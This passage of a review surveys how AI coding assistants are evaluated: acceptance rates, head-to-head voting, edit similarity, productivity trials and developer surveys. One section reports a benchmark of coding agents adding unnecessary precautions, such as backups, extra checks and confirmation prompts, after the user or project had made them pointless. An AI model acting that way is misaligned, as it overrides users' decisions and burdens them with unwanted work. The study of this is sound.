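Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, and a company can raise the acceptance rate without improving its tool. For example, Ziegler and colleagues describe cutting each suggestion in half and offering the two parts one after the other. Suppose a developer used to accept one suggestion in ten. She now accepts both halves of the good one and rejects the first half of each of the other nine, so she accepts 2 out of 11. The acceptance rate rises from 10% to 18%, but she gets the same code with two keystrokes instead of one.

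A company could also show suggestions only when the model is almost certain to be right. The acceptance rate would rise, but developers would get no help with difficult code. The daily count of accepted suggestions would probably fall, so it helps to look at both numbers. In GitHub's survey, Ziegler and colleagues could predict perceived productivity slightly better when they combined the acceptance rate with the number of suggestions shown per hour.

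The acceptance rate means little for a coding agent, because the developer may approve several whole files at once or let the agent save its work without asking. If the developer is asked once and accepts, the rate is 100%, even if they rewrite most of the code the next day. Researchers who study agents instead look at how much of the code reaches the developer's commits, the saved versions of a project.

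The acceptance rate is still useful for comparing two versions of a completion tool. A company can randomly assign users to the old or the new model and keep everything else the same, including the interface, the length of the suggestions and the rules for displaying them. A difference in acceptance then probably comes from the model. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the measure for such small changes, but not for comparing tools that work in very different ways. They add that a higher average can hide worse results for people who use less common programming languages, so a company should check those groups separately.

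### Votes inside the editor

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because each company's tool has its own users and interface. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by showing the same developer suggestions from two models at once, one above the other, through a free extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. The developer can accept either suggestion or keep typing to ignore both, and each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote the suggestion. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models while doing their own work.

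Chi and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of one-to-one contests. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and estimates the probability that model i wins a vote against model j:

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The highest-ranked model, DeepSeek Coder, had a strength of 0.07, and the lowest-ranked, GPT-4o mini, had −0.15. This gives DeepSeek Coder about a 55% chance of winning a vote between them, compared with 50% if they were equally strong.

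The real difference between these models may be larger, because developers chose the upper suggestion 86% of the time. The extension randomised which model appeared on top, so this habit didn't favour any model. But if position decided many of the votes, it moved every model's results closer to 50%.

The ranking had little in common with those from offline tests. Chi and colleagues compared it with three benchmarks that run models on fixed problems, and found rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, was higher, at 0.62. Each comparison included at most ten models, so none of these figures is precise.

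Chi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the kind of work people were doing. Algorithm problems are common in coding benchmarks but made up only 18% of the code in Copilot Arena. When they compared votes on algorithm problems with those on websites and server software, the win rate changed substantially in 28 of 90 possible cases. Comparing Python with all other languages produced only 6 such changes. A model's performance on short algorithm puzzles may therefore be a poor predictor of whether people will prefer it for building a website, whatever language they use.

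The longer developers waited for the two suggestions, the less likely they were to accept either one. A company could therefore raise its acceptance rate by making the tool faster without improving the code. Developers would benefit from the shorter wait, but the higher rate wouldn't mean that the suggestions were better. The extension displayed the two suggestions only once both were ready, so that speed wouldn't affect the votes. Chi and colleagues also recalculated the ranking, adjusting for waiting time and for the length of the suggestions, since people tended to prefer longer ones. A few models in the middle swapped places, but the top and bottom groups stayed the same.

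A vote gives better evidence about models than a simple acceptance rate, because the same developer compares both models on the same code. But developers typically voted within about seven seconds, and the vote doesn't show whether they kept the code. Chi and colleagues suggest measuring whether code persists in later versions of their evaluation. Their method also leaves out cases where developers rejected both suggestions, so a model could win many votes and still be unhelpful most of the time.

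### Edit similarity and the work saved

Studies with live users are slow and expensive, so companies also want scores they can calculate automatically whenever they change a model. Many of these scores still measure correctness. For example, *Copilot Evaluation Harness* (Agarwal, Chan and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an assistant's output is valid code, removes a warning or passes the project's tests.

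Dibia and colleagues, whose programmers found many failing solutions useful, looked for a score that would give such code partial credit. One candidate was edit similarity, which estimates how much of the work the model has already done. It starts with the edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the generated code into a reference solution. It then divides this by the length of the longer text:

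edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Suppose the reference solution for `add_two_numbers` is `return a + b`, which has 12 characters. A model that writes `return a - b` has one character wrong, so its edit similarity is 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. Another model writes `return sum([a, b])`, which is correct but has 18 characters and an edit distance of 9, so it scores 0.50. Edit similarity alone would rank the wrong answer above the correct one.

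Dibia and colleagues therefore combined it with the test result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

combined score = min(1, test result + edit similarity)

Any solution that passes now scores 1, however it is written, and one that fails gets credit for its similarity to the reference. In the example, `return sum([a, b])` scores 1 and `return a - b` scores 0.92.

The combined score matched the programmers' ratings of value better than either of its parts, with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.61 for the test result and 0.48 for edit similarity. The improvement came from the failing solutions. Programmers usually gave failing code low ratings when it looked very different from the reference, but their ratings varied widely when it looked similar.

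Edit similarity was less successful at its original purpose, estimating the effort needed to fix code. Its correlation with programmers' ratings of that effort was 0.51, compared with 0.62 for the simple test result. Edit similarity counts the characters that must change but ignores the time it takes to find the mistake. Replacing the minus sign in `return a - b` takes one keystroke, but a developer might need half an hour to find the error in a 50-line function.

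Unlike developers at work, the programmers in this study saw the reference solution next to the model's code before they rated its value, so they could easily spot what was missing. Without a correct answer for comparison, they might have found nearly correct code less useful, or even misleading. Dibia and colleagues devised the combined score after examining the same ratings they used to test it, so its correlation could be lower on new data.

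### Readability, style and ease of review

Edit similarity gives credit to code that fails, but it can't distinguish good code from bad among passing solutions, because they all receive the same combined score. *Beyond Pass@k*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces a measure for this purpose, the Human-Centric Composite Score, which covers readability, adherence to the developer's style, and ease of review. The researchers built a set of 1,800 coding tasks, each with a profile of a developer's preferred style, and collected reviews from 120 developers.

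They describe the score as related to correctness but "structurally distinct" from it. Across six families of models, however, its correlation with pass@1 was 0.92, so the two measures share about 85% of their variation (0.92 squared). A company that already knew these models' pass@1 results would learn little more from the new score when choosing between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest composite score but not the highest pass@1, though one such exception could easily be due to chance.

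Six models are also too few to show how closely the measures are related. A standard 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.99, so readability and correctness could be clearly different qualities or almost impossible to tell apart.

The researchers' training experiment gives better evidence that the measures differ. They trained a model on pairs of solutions in which one had the higher composite score. The model's composite score rose by 16 points, while its pass@1 fell by one percentage point. If the composite score measured only correctness, pass@1 should have risen too.

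Training a model on a score usually raises that score, so the effect on people matters more. When developers reviewed code optimised in this way, their average review time fell by 28%. The share of defects they found rose by 15 percentage points, which suggests they weren't simply reading less carefully. This is good evidence that the score measures something useful to reviewers. It doesn't show that the code is easier to change months later, which would take an experiment like the one Borg and colleagues ran on maintainability.

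### Unnecessary precautions by coding agents

Agents can complete a task correctly and still do work that nobody wanted. An agent asked to delete a file that a script can recreate in seconds might back it up, add a check for the missing file and ask the user to confirm the deletion. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take precautions that the project or the instructions have already made unnecessary.

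Their benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 200 pairs of tasks from 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in a pair differ in only one fact. For example, the project in one task might show that a script can recreate a file, while the other task lacks this information, so a backup would be reasonable. In other pairs, the fact is that an automatic system already runs the tests, that the user wants only a certain number of checks, or that the user has made a final decision and accepts the risk. The fact is always given as a statement, such as "this is the final version", and never as an order, such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out what is unnecessary.

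Luo and colleagues calculate two scores from these pairs:

violation rate = runs with an unnecessary precaution / all runs with the evidence

evidence responsiveness = 1 − (violation rate / rate of the same precautions without the evidence)

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, took the precautions in 51.3% of runs without the evidence and 17.7% of runs with it. Its responsiveness is 1 − 17.7/51.3, or about 66%. Claude Opus 5 went from 78.7% to 58.7%, so its responsiveness is only 25%. Both scores are necessary because an agent that never took precautions would have a perfect violation rate of 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest violation rate of the eight models, 11.2%, partly because it took few of the precautions even without the evidence (30.0%).

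An LLM judged whether each of the 9,600 runs contained an unnecessary precaution. Luo and colleagues compared its judgments with human labels for 200 runs and found 96.5% agreement, with a kappa of 0.93.

Correctness tests would have missed most of the problem, since 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary precautions still passed. Luo and colleagues call avoiding such precautions an "independent capability", because models that completed more tasks did not have significantly lower violation rates. But this comparison has a similar weakness to the one in *Beyond Pass@k*. The rank correlation between task success and violation rate was 0.55, which with only eight models could be due to chance or to a real tendency for more capable agents to be more cautious.

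To find out whether developers mind the extra work, Luo and colleagues asked 20 of them to rate 800 runs that had all passed their tests. The developers didn't know which model had produced a run or how the judge had labelled it. Their average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 2.58 for runs with unnecessary precautions and 3.85 for runs without them, a difference of 1.27 points. They would have accepted 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions without changes, compared with 78% of the others. The difference in satisfaction was largest, at 1.55 points, when the agent had gone beyond a limit on how much checking to do.

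This kind of acceptance means more than a press of the tab key, because the developers had examined finished work before deciding. The size of the effect is less certain, because the rating form also asked them to mark unnecessary actions, which may have made them look for faults they would otherwise have ignored. None of them was responsible for the projects, so an extra backup may also have bothered them more than it would someone who could lose their own data.

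## Do developers know whether an assistant makes them faster?

GitHub's researchers recommended the acceptance rate because, of the counts they tested, it best matched how productive developers said they were. That is a good reason only if developers can tell how much an assistant helps them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of two coding agents at Microsoft, distinguishes between what developers report, how they perform on set tasks and what they ship, and warns that the reports may not match the shipped work. In some experiments, researchers timed people and also asked them how much time they had saved, so the answers can be checked against the measured times.

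### Questionnaires on productivity, trust and workload

Researchers usually measure perceived productivity by asking developers whether they agree with statements like those in GitHub's survey, or by asking for a number, such as the hours they save each week. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), who reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and productivity in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, point out that someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool makes no difference or that it slows them down. The wording can therefore hide a slowdown, which a scale from "much slower" to "much faster" would show.

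Questions about satisfaction and trust can get different answers, because a developer may like working with an assistant and still check every line rather than rely on what it produces. In the papers that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, most results on productivity were positive, but five of the eight results on how developers judged the tool were negative, mainly because of inaccurate code.

Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA developed in the 1980s for jobs such as flying an aircraft. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. The original version gives more weight to the ratings that matter most for the task, but many researchers average the six.

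Suppose a developer working alone gives ratings of 70, 10, 60, 65, 35 and 30, in that order, for an average of 45. On a similar task with an assistant, she gives 40, 10, 60, 40, 60 and 30, for an average of 40. Her overall workload has fallen slightly, but her frustration has risen from 35 to 60, so researchers learn more from the separate scales than from the average. A low workload also doesn't show that the work went well. Some users prefer agents that leave them understanding less of the code, and handing over the thinking could lower the score for mental demand.

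### The SPACE framework

Nicole Forsgren, Margaret-Anne Storey and colleagues published the SPACE framework in 2021, before AI assistants were common. Their argument was that no single number can represent a developer's productivity. The name is an acronym of five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How developers feel about their work and tools | Rating of satisfaction with an assistant |
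| Performance | How good the results are | Share of releases that cause a failure |
| Activity | How much developers do | Pull requests per week |
| Communication and collaboration | How well people work together | Time until a colleague reviews a change |
| Efficiency and flow | How smoothly the work goes | Interruptions per day |

A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it becomes part of the project. An assistant that helps everyone submit more pull requests would improve activity, but it could harm collaboration if reviewers can't keep up.

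Researchers have rarely measured all five dimensions. Wittig and colleagues found 187 measures across the 45 papers they reviewed, but a typical paper used about five or six. Of the 27 papers explicitly about productivity, only five used SPACE. Most concentrated on time and the amount of code or other output, and only three of the 45 measured well-being.

In the papers on productivity, 71% of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Wittig and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because many results come from the same papers. The two sets of results also come from different people doing different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that any particular developer misjudged their own productivity.

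### Early trials of completion tools

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random, and timed each programmer from opening the assignment until the code passed all 12 tests. The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, so Copilot clearly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

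Afterwards, the programmers with Copilot estimated that it had made them 35% more productive on average, which was too low. The programmers without Copilot watched a one-minute demonstration and guessed how much it would have helped them, and their average was also 35%. The averages matched even though one group had used Copilot for an hour, which suggests that both groups were reporting what they expected from such a tool.

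The estimate is even further off if "35% more productive" means 35% more work per hour, because the measured times correspond to 126% more. A 35% increase would reduce the time a task takes by only 26%.

The conditions suited Copilot. Web servers are a common exercise, so the model had probably seen many similar programs in training, and the participants could see the tests. They also had a strong reason to hurry, because Peng and colleagues paid $160 to anyone who finished within 30 minutes and only $20 to anyone who took more than 150. The researchers did not measure code quality, and most of them worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

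Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, got a different result in a study of 24 participants, all but one students. Each participant did one short Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, an older tool that suggests a single word or symbol at a time. The average time was 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five participants failed to finish their task with Copilot and two with IntelliSense, which could also be due to chance. The averages exclude unfinished attempts, so they probably make Copilot look slightly faster than it was.

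Even so, 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot, and 23 called it more helpful. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the helpfulness of its code at 6.16, compared with 4.45 for IntelliSense. They liked that it gave them a starting point and that they didn't have to search the web. But only ten felt more confident about Copilot's code, and half found it hard to understand or change. In three of the five failures with Copilot, the participant accepted incorrect code and ran out of time debugging it.

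These two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. With 24 people, Vaithilingam and colleagues could have detected a saving as large as the one in the web server task, but they probably couldn't have distinguished a 10% saving from chance. Paradis, Grey and colleagues later found a result in between in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). They gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task, typical of work at a large company, and estimated that AI features reduced the time by about 21%, though their confidence interval was also wide.

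### Counting output at three companies

A set task is easy to time but may not resemble a developer's job. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) instead uses experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own staff between 2022 and 2023. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before the others. The main measure of output was how many pull requests each developer completed per week.

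Many of the developers who could use Copilot didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore underestimate the effect on people who used the tool, while a comparison of users with non-users would no longer be random. Cui and colleagues used a method called instrumental variables to deal with this. In its simplest form, it divides the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use:

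effect on users = difference in output / difference in share using the tool

If the invited group completes 4% more pull requests and its share of users is 40 percentage points higher, the effect on users is 0.04/0.40, or 10%. This assumes an invitation has no effect on people who ignore it. The division also magnifies random variation, which is one reason the results are imprecise despite the large number of participants.

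Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot increased completed pull requests by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimates by company were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at a manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that experiment lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

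METR objects to this kind of measure because developers can split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues reply that the size of a pull request should stay fairly stable because each company has its own customs about how much work goes into one. That is plausible for a completion tool, but an assistant could change those customs. Cui and colleagues also found that developers built their code (turned it into a program they could run) 38% more often. They may have got more done, or they may have accepted more suggestions and then checked whether they worked. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, which fits the second explanation. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, so quality may have changed in different directions at the two companies.

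RDEL's *How do AI coding tools actually change developer work?* describes another trial, in which Microsoft and the Institute for Work Life followed 228 engineers who kept daily diaries for three weeks. Some had just received Copilot, some agreed to avoid AI tools, and some were already using Copilot. According to DX's *Findings from Microsoft’s 3-week study on Copilot use*, developers found Copilot more useful and enjoyable after using it regularly, but their coding time and pull request activity did not change significantly. Three weeks may have been too short for a modest improvement to show up in the logs.

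### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* gives a clear example of developers misjudging their own speed. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. Between February and June 2025, METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they chose themselves.

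Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, they were free to use any tool, or none. Most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. If they couldn't, they had to work without any generative AI. The developers recorded how long they spent on each task, including any changes after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens as well. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR then calculated:

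change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. When METR asked them at the end of the study, they believed it had reduced the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the AI group had by chance been given slightly harder tasks. METR could use the developers' forecasts to adjust for this because these forecasts predicted quite well which tasks would take longest. Their correlation with the recorded times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Although the developers could judge the size of a task, they were wrong about how AI would change the time it took.

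Developers likely misjudge their speed in part because they do each task only once and never find out how long it would have taken the other way. Using AI also changes how the work feels. In 74 screen recordings that METR analysed, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent some of their time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and they were idle slightly more. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, or they may have known that AI slowed them down and not minded. METR found it unclear whether developers were trading speed for ease.

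METR found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers overestimated AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. The projects were large and complex, and the tools lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a strange line of code had to stay. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again by hand.

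METR warned against applying the result to other settings, such as small new projects or unfamiliar codebases. The result also applies only to the tools of early 2025, which were much less capable than current coding agents.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this trial with the one by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers underestimated the benefit, and attributes the difference to task complexity. That may be part of the explanation, but the trials also used different tools and programmers with different experience. A simpler explanation is that both groups estimated a moderate benefit, 35% in Peng and colleagues' trial and 20% in this one, while the real effects were far apart.

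Overestimates also occur outside programming. Microsoft (2024) tested its Copilot for office work on 147 freelancers, who used it for tasks such as summarising a meeting and finding information in emails. The users said it had saved them 36 minutes, but the measured saving was 12 minutes.

### Why the second trial underestimated AI

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which started in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

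METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that barred AI on half of their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

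Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, five would take 90 minutes each and the other five would take 40, reducing the total from 1,000 minutes to 650, a saving of 35%. But she is unwilling to do the second five without AI, so she submits only the first five. A coin flip decides whether she does each of those with or without AI, and the trial compares 100 minutes with 90, a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct this underestimate, because she left out the other tasks before the coin flip.

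The same thing happens when the people who benefit most refuse to take part. It can also happen after the coin flip, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the longest tasks are missing, the average time without AI looks too short.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Timing tasks had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent did the task. METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

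In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of this selection in METR's published data. The estimated time saving was 6% across all tasks, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference. If developers tended to hold back the tasks with large expected savings, the trial would have missed some of the benefit. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them more, and arrived at a saving of about 20%. This illustrates how much selection might matter, but nobody measured the missing tasks.

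### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate figure for speed can exaggerate how much an assistant helps, because people start doing things they wouldn't have done without it. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, where AI doesn't help. She spends the other 4 hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, so she appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks on the website, and if it is only slightly useful, the value of her week has hardly changed.

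METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking about speed and value separately. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. There were three questions about value, including how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to these ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When asked in the same words about different dates, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027.

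These answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also examined seven people who answered ten or more to at least two of the value questions, and it was confident that the two whose published work it could see had exaggerated. The sample was also unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and only 87 of the 349 respondents were software engineers.

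METR's consistency checks can't show whether developers' estimates are accurate, because people can be consistently wrong. The different measures of value were moderately correlated, and METR removed only 3% of the original respondents because of anomalies in their answers. But the developers in the 2025 trial were also consistent. They estimated similar speedups before and after their work, although they were actually slower with AI.

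### Satisfaction and the six factors at BNY Mellon

Developers care about more than the time an assistant saves them. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about Copilot answered by 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34, so time saved accounts for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied despite reporting that they saved no more than half an hour a week, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied.

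Both answers are self-reports, so the gap between them doesn't show whether people were right about the time. The lowest answer available for time was "No time savings", so a developer whom Copilot had slowed down couldn't report it. Wittig and colleagues found the same problem in other questionnaires.

Chen and colleagues then interviewed 11 people at the bank, including three managers, about what productivity meant to them. They grouped the answers into six factors and checked whether two older frameworks, SPACE and DORA, included these factors. DORA measures how often and how reliably a team releases software.

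| Factor | Example of a question | In SPACE or DORA? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Do developers still need to ask colleagues or search the web? | No |
| Frustration and cognitive load | How often do wrong suggestions annoy them? | SPACE |
| Task completion | Do they finish tasks sooner and to a good standard? | DORA |
| Ease of peer review | Does AI-written code need more review comments? | SPACE |
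| Technical expertise | Do junior developers still learn to solve problems themselves? | No |
| Ownership of work | Do developers feel responsible for the code and know it well? | No |

Technical expertise and ownership are the most important additions, because they may change only after months or years. One interviewee said that someone who has written most of a program knows where to look when it breaks. Another worried that a new team member might accept working code without learning the technology behind it. A third said that some of the skills developers may lose are like handwriting, which matters less than it once did.

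The case for self-sufficiency as a new factor is weaker. Interviewees valued Copilot because they no longer had to interrupt their work to find help, and SPACE already covers interruptions under efficiency and flow. Chen and colleagues treat self-sufficiency as separate because older tools had little effect on how much developers depended on other people.

The same assistant can improve one factor and harm another. Interviewees said that Copilot helped them write new features faster, but worried that juniors would rely on it too much. One said that a day's work on tests and documentation now took an hour. Many found it little help for reorganising old code, because most of that work is understanding what to change. These are the opinions of 11 people at one bank, and the study didn't cover coding agents.

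### What self-report can be used for

A questionnaire is the most direct way to measure satisfaction, frustration and trust, and to learn why developers dislike a tool. It can also reveal problems that a company didn't know to look for. METR values surveys for this reason, and because they are cheap and can reach people and kinds of work that an experiment would miss.

Self-report is a poor way to measure how much time an assistant saves. The programmers in the web server task underestimated a large saving, the office workers overestimated a small one threefold, and METR's developers reported a saving when they had lost time. No single correction, such as subtracting a fixed amount, would fix all three estimates. A company that needs the figure, for example to decide whether a tool is worth its price, has to compare similar work with and without the tool.

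Better survey design may reduce the error. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, defining the question more carefully, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who might give less biased answers than the developers. It has not yet compared managers' answers with measured results. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt that outsiders would be more accurate. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39% and 38% respectively, which was further from the measured result than the developers' estimates.

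## What do recorded sessions show about collaboration with coding agents?

Developers can misjudge how much time an assistant saves, but session logs don't depend on their impressions. A log contains each request, each change the agent made and each complaint the developer typed, and researchers can compare it with the code the developer finally saved. Complaints are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a developer who writes "use the existing date routine instead" may be correcting a mistake or adding a detail that nobody had mentioned. In pair programming, adding such details is part of the navigator's job.

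### What developers ask for in their rule files

Many projects contain a rule file, a list of standing instructions that a coding agent reads along with every request. Developers write these files to get their own work done, so the files may be a better guide to what developers want than survey answers. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 rule files, each from a different project at one large technology company. Two of the researchers sorted the rules in 15 files by hand, and an LLM applied their categories to the rest. In five files that the researchers checked, 94.4% of the LLM's labels were correct, and it gave 91.2% of the labels it should have.

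The result is a list of 15 behaviours, which Dong and colleagues group under four expectations:

| Expectation | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Adhere to standards and processes | Follow established best practices; follow the project's own workflows and conventions |
| Ensure code quality and reliability | Keep to the code style; write readable and maintainable code; build robust and fast software |
| Solve problems effectively | Understand the project before acting; check work without being told; work in small steps; stay on task; infer intent from context; learn from examples in the code |
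| Collaborate with the user | Communicate effectively; seek help and clarification; plan together and weigh options; learn from feedback |

Only the last row is about how the agent deals directly with the developer, but the others also affect the collaboration. For example, an agent that edits unrelated files gives the developer more to review.

Some of the behaviours conflict. An agent asks fewer questions when it infers intent from context and more when it seeks clarification, so the number of questions alone doesn't show whether the collaboration is good. An agent that plans with the developer, by presenting a plan and waiting for approval, gives the developer more chances to object, so counting objections could make it look worse than an agent that never asks for approval.

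The files probably contain little about what agents already do well, since nobody needs to write a rule for that. They also come from a company where new code has to fit into a large existing codebase. Dong and colleagues looked separately at requests to an agent for building quick prototypes, and concluded that developers' expectations could change with the type of work.

### How developers divide the work

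Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about which tasks humans and agents should do. Of the 242 people who gave usable answers, 171 used coding agents at least monthly. Respondents rated 19 tasks from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone). Agent users kept most decisions about goals and quality for themselves, with average ratings of 1.71 for judging whether a change is ready to ship and 1.88 for deciding what a task has to achieve. They gave agents most of the work on throwaway prototypes (4.17) and mechanical clean-up (4.01).

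Reviewing a change for gaps and risks averaged 3.01, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, and Ververs and colleagues classify it as a shared task. But only 28% of agent users wanted to split it about equally, while 36% wanted the human to do most or all of it and 36% wanted the agent to. The average therefore reflects disagreement among developers more than a common way of working.

The survey also described two styles of work. Developer and agent can divide the job, with the developer inspecting the result, or they can work on it together throughout, which takes continuous attention but leaves the developer with a better grasp of the code. Among agent users, 34% leaned towards working together on a familiar task that is easy to check, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements. A long conversation with many corrections may therefore mean that the developer chose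 to work together with the agent because the task was difficult.

The 154 respondents who described their ideal in their own words didn't all mean the same thing by collaboration. Most named steps that they would do with the agent, and the most common method was to question it until they understood its code. Others regarded the whole process as collaboration, including the parts that the agent does alone. A few gave only personal preferences, such as wanting to make the software themselves. One respondent wrote, "The dream is 0% collab 100% divide." A session of one request and no discussion would suit that person much better than someone who wants to understand the code.

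Ververs and colleagues also asked about "togetherness", a term from research on human pairs for how well each partner understands the other's thinking about the product, the goal and the process. They had 140 agent users rate the most togetherness they had ever reached with a person and with an agent. About as many users gave the higher rating to an agent as to a person, and those who gave it to a person had more experience of pair programming. The ratings come from only one partner and describe a best occasion, so they don't show what a typical session is like.

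The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The disagreements still show that no single pattern of messages would suit everyone.

### How SWE-chat traces code to a commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves a log of each agent session alongside the project's code. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. Users sent over 229,000 messages, and the agents carried out 2 million actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Other researchers have used these sessions to build benchmarks with simulated users.

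Developers asked the agent to explain existing code more often than to write new code (18.2% of messages versus 12.1%). In 25.0% of sessions, the developer wrote every line that went into the commit, though the agent may still have helped by explaining the code or finding a bug.

Baumann and colleagues call another 33.9% of sessions "collaborative", because both the developer and the agent wrote some of the committed lines. They call the remaining 41.1% "vibe coding", because the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. These labels depend only on who typed the code, so a developer who spends an hour discussing a design with the agent and then lets it type all the code would count as a vibe coder. Many of the people in the survey by Ververs and colleagues would call that collaboration.

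To find out which lines came from the agent, Baumann and colleagues start with the files as they were in the previous commit. They replay the agent's edits in order, compare each file before and after every edit, and label the new lines as the agent's. Then they check which of these lines are in the version that the developer committed. This gives two measures:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

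code survival rate = agent's lines in the commit / agent's lines left after its own rewrites

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and later replaces 9 of them itself, leaving 91. The developer commits 59 of those and deletes or rewrites the other 32. The coding efficiency is 59/100, or 59%, and the code survival rate is 59/91, or about 65%. Coding efficiency is lower because it counts the 9 lines the agent replaced as waste, while the survival rate measures only how much of the remaining code the developer kept.

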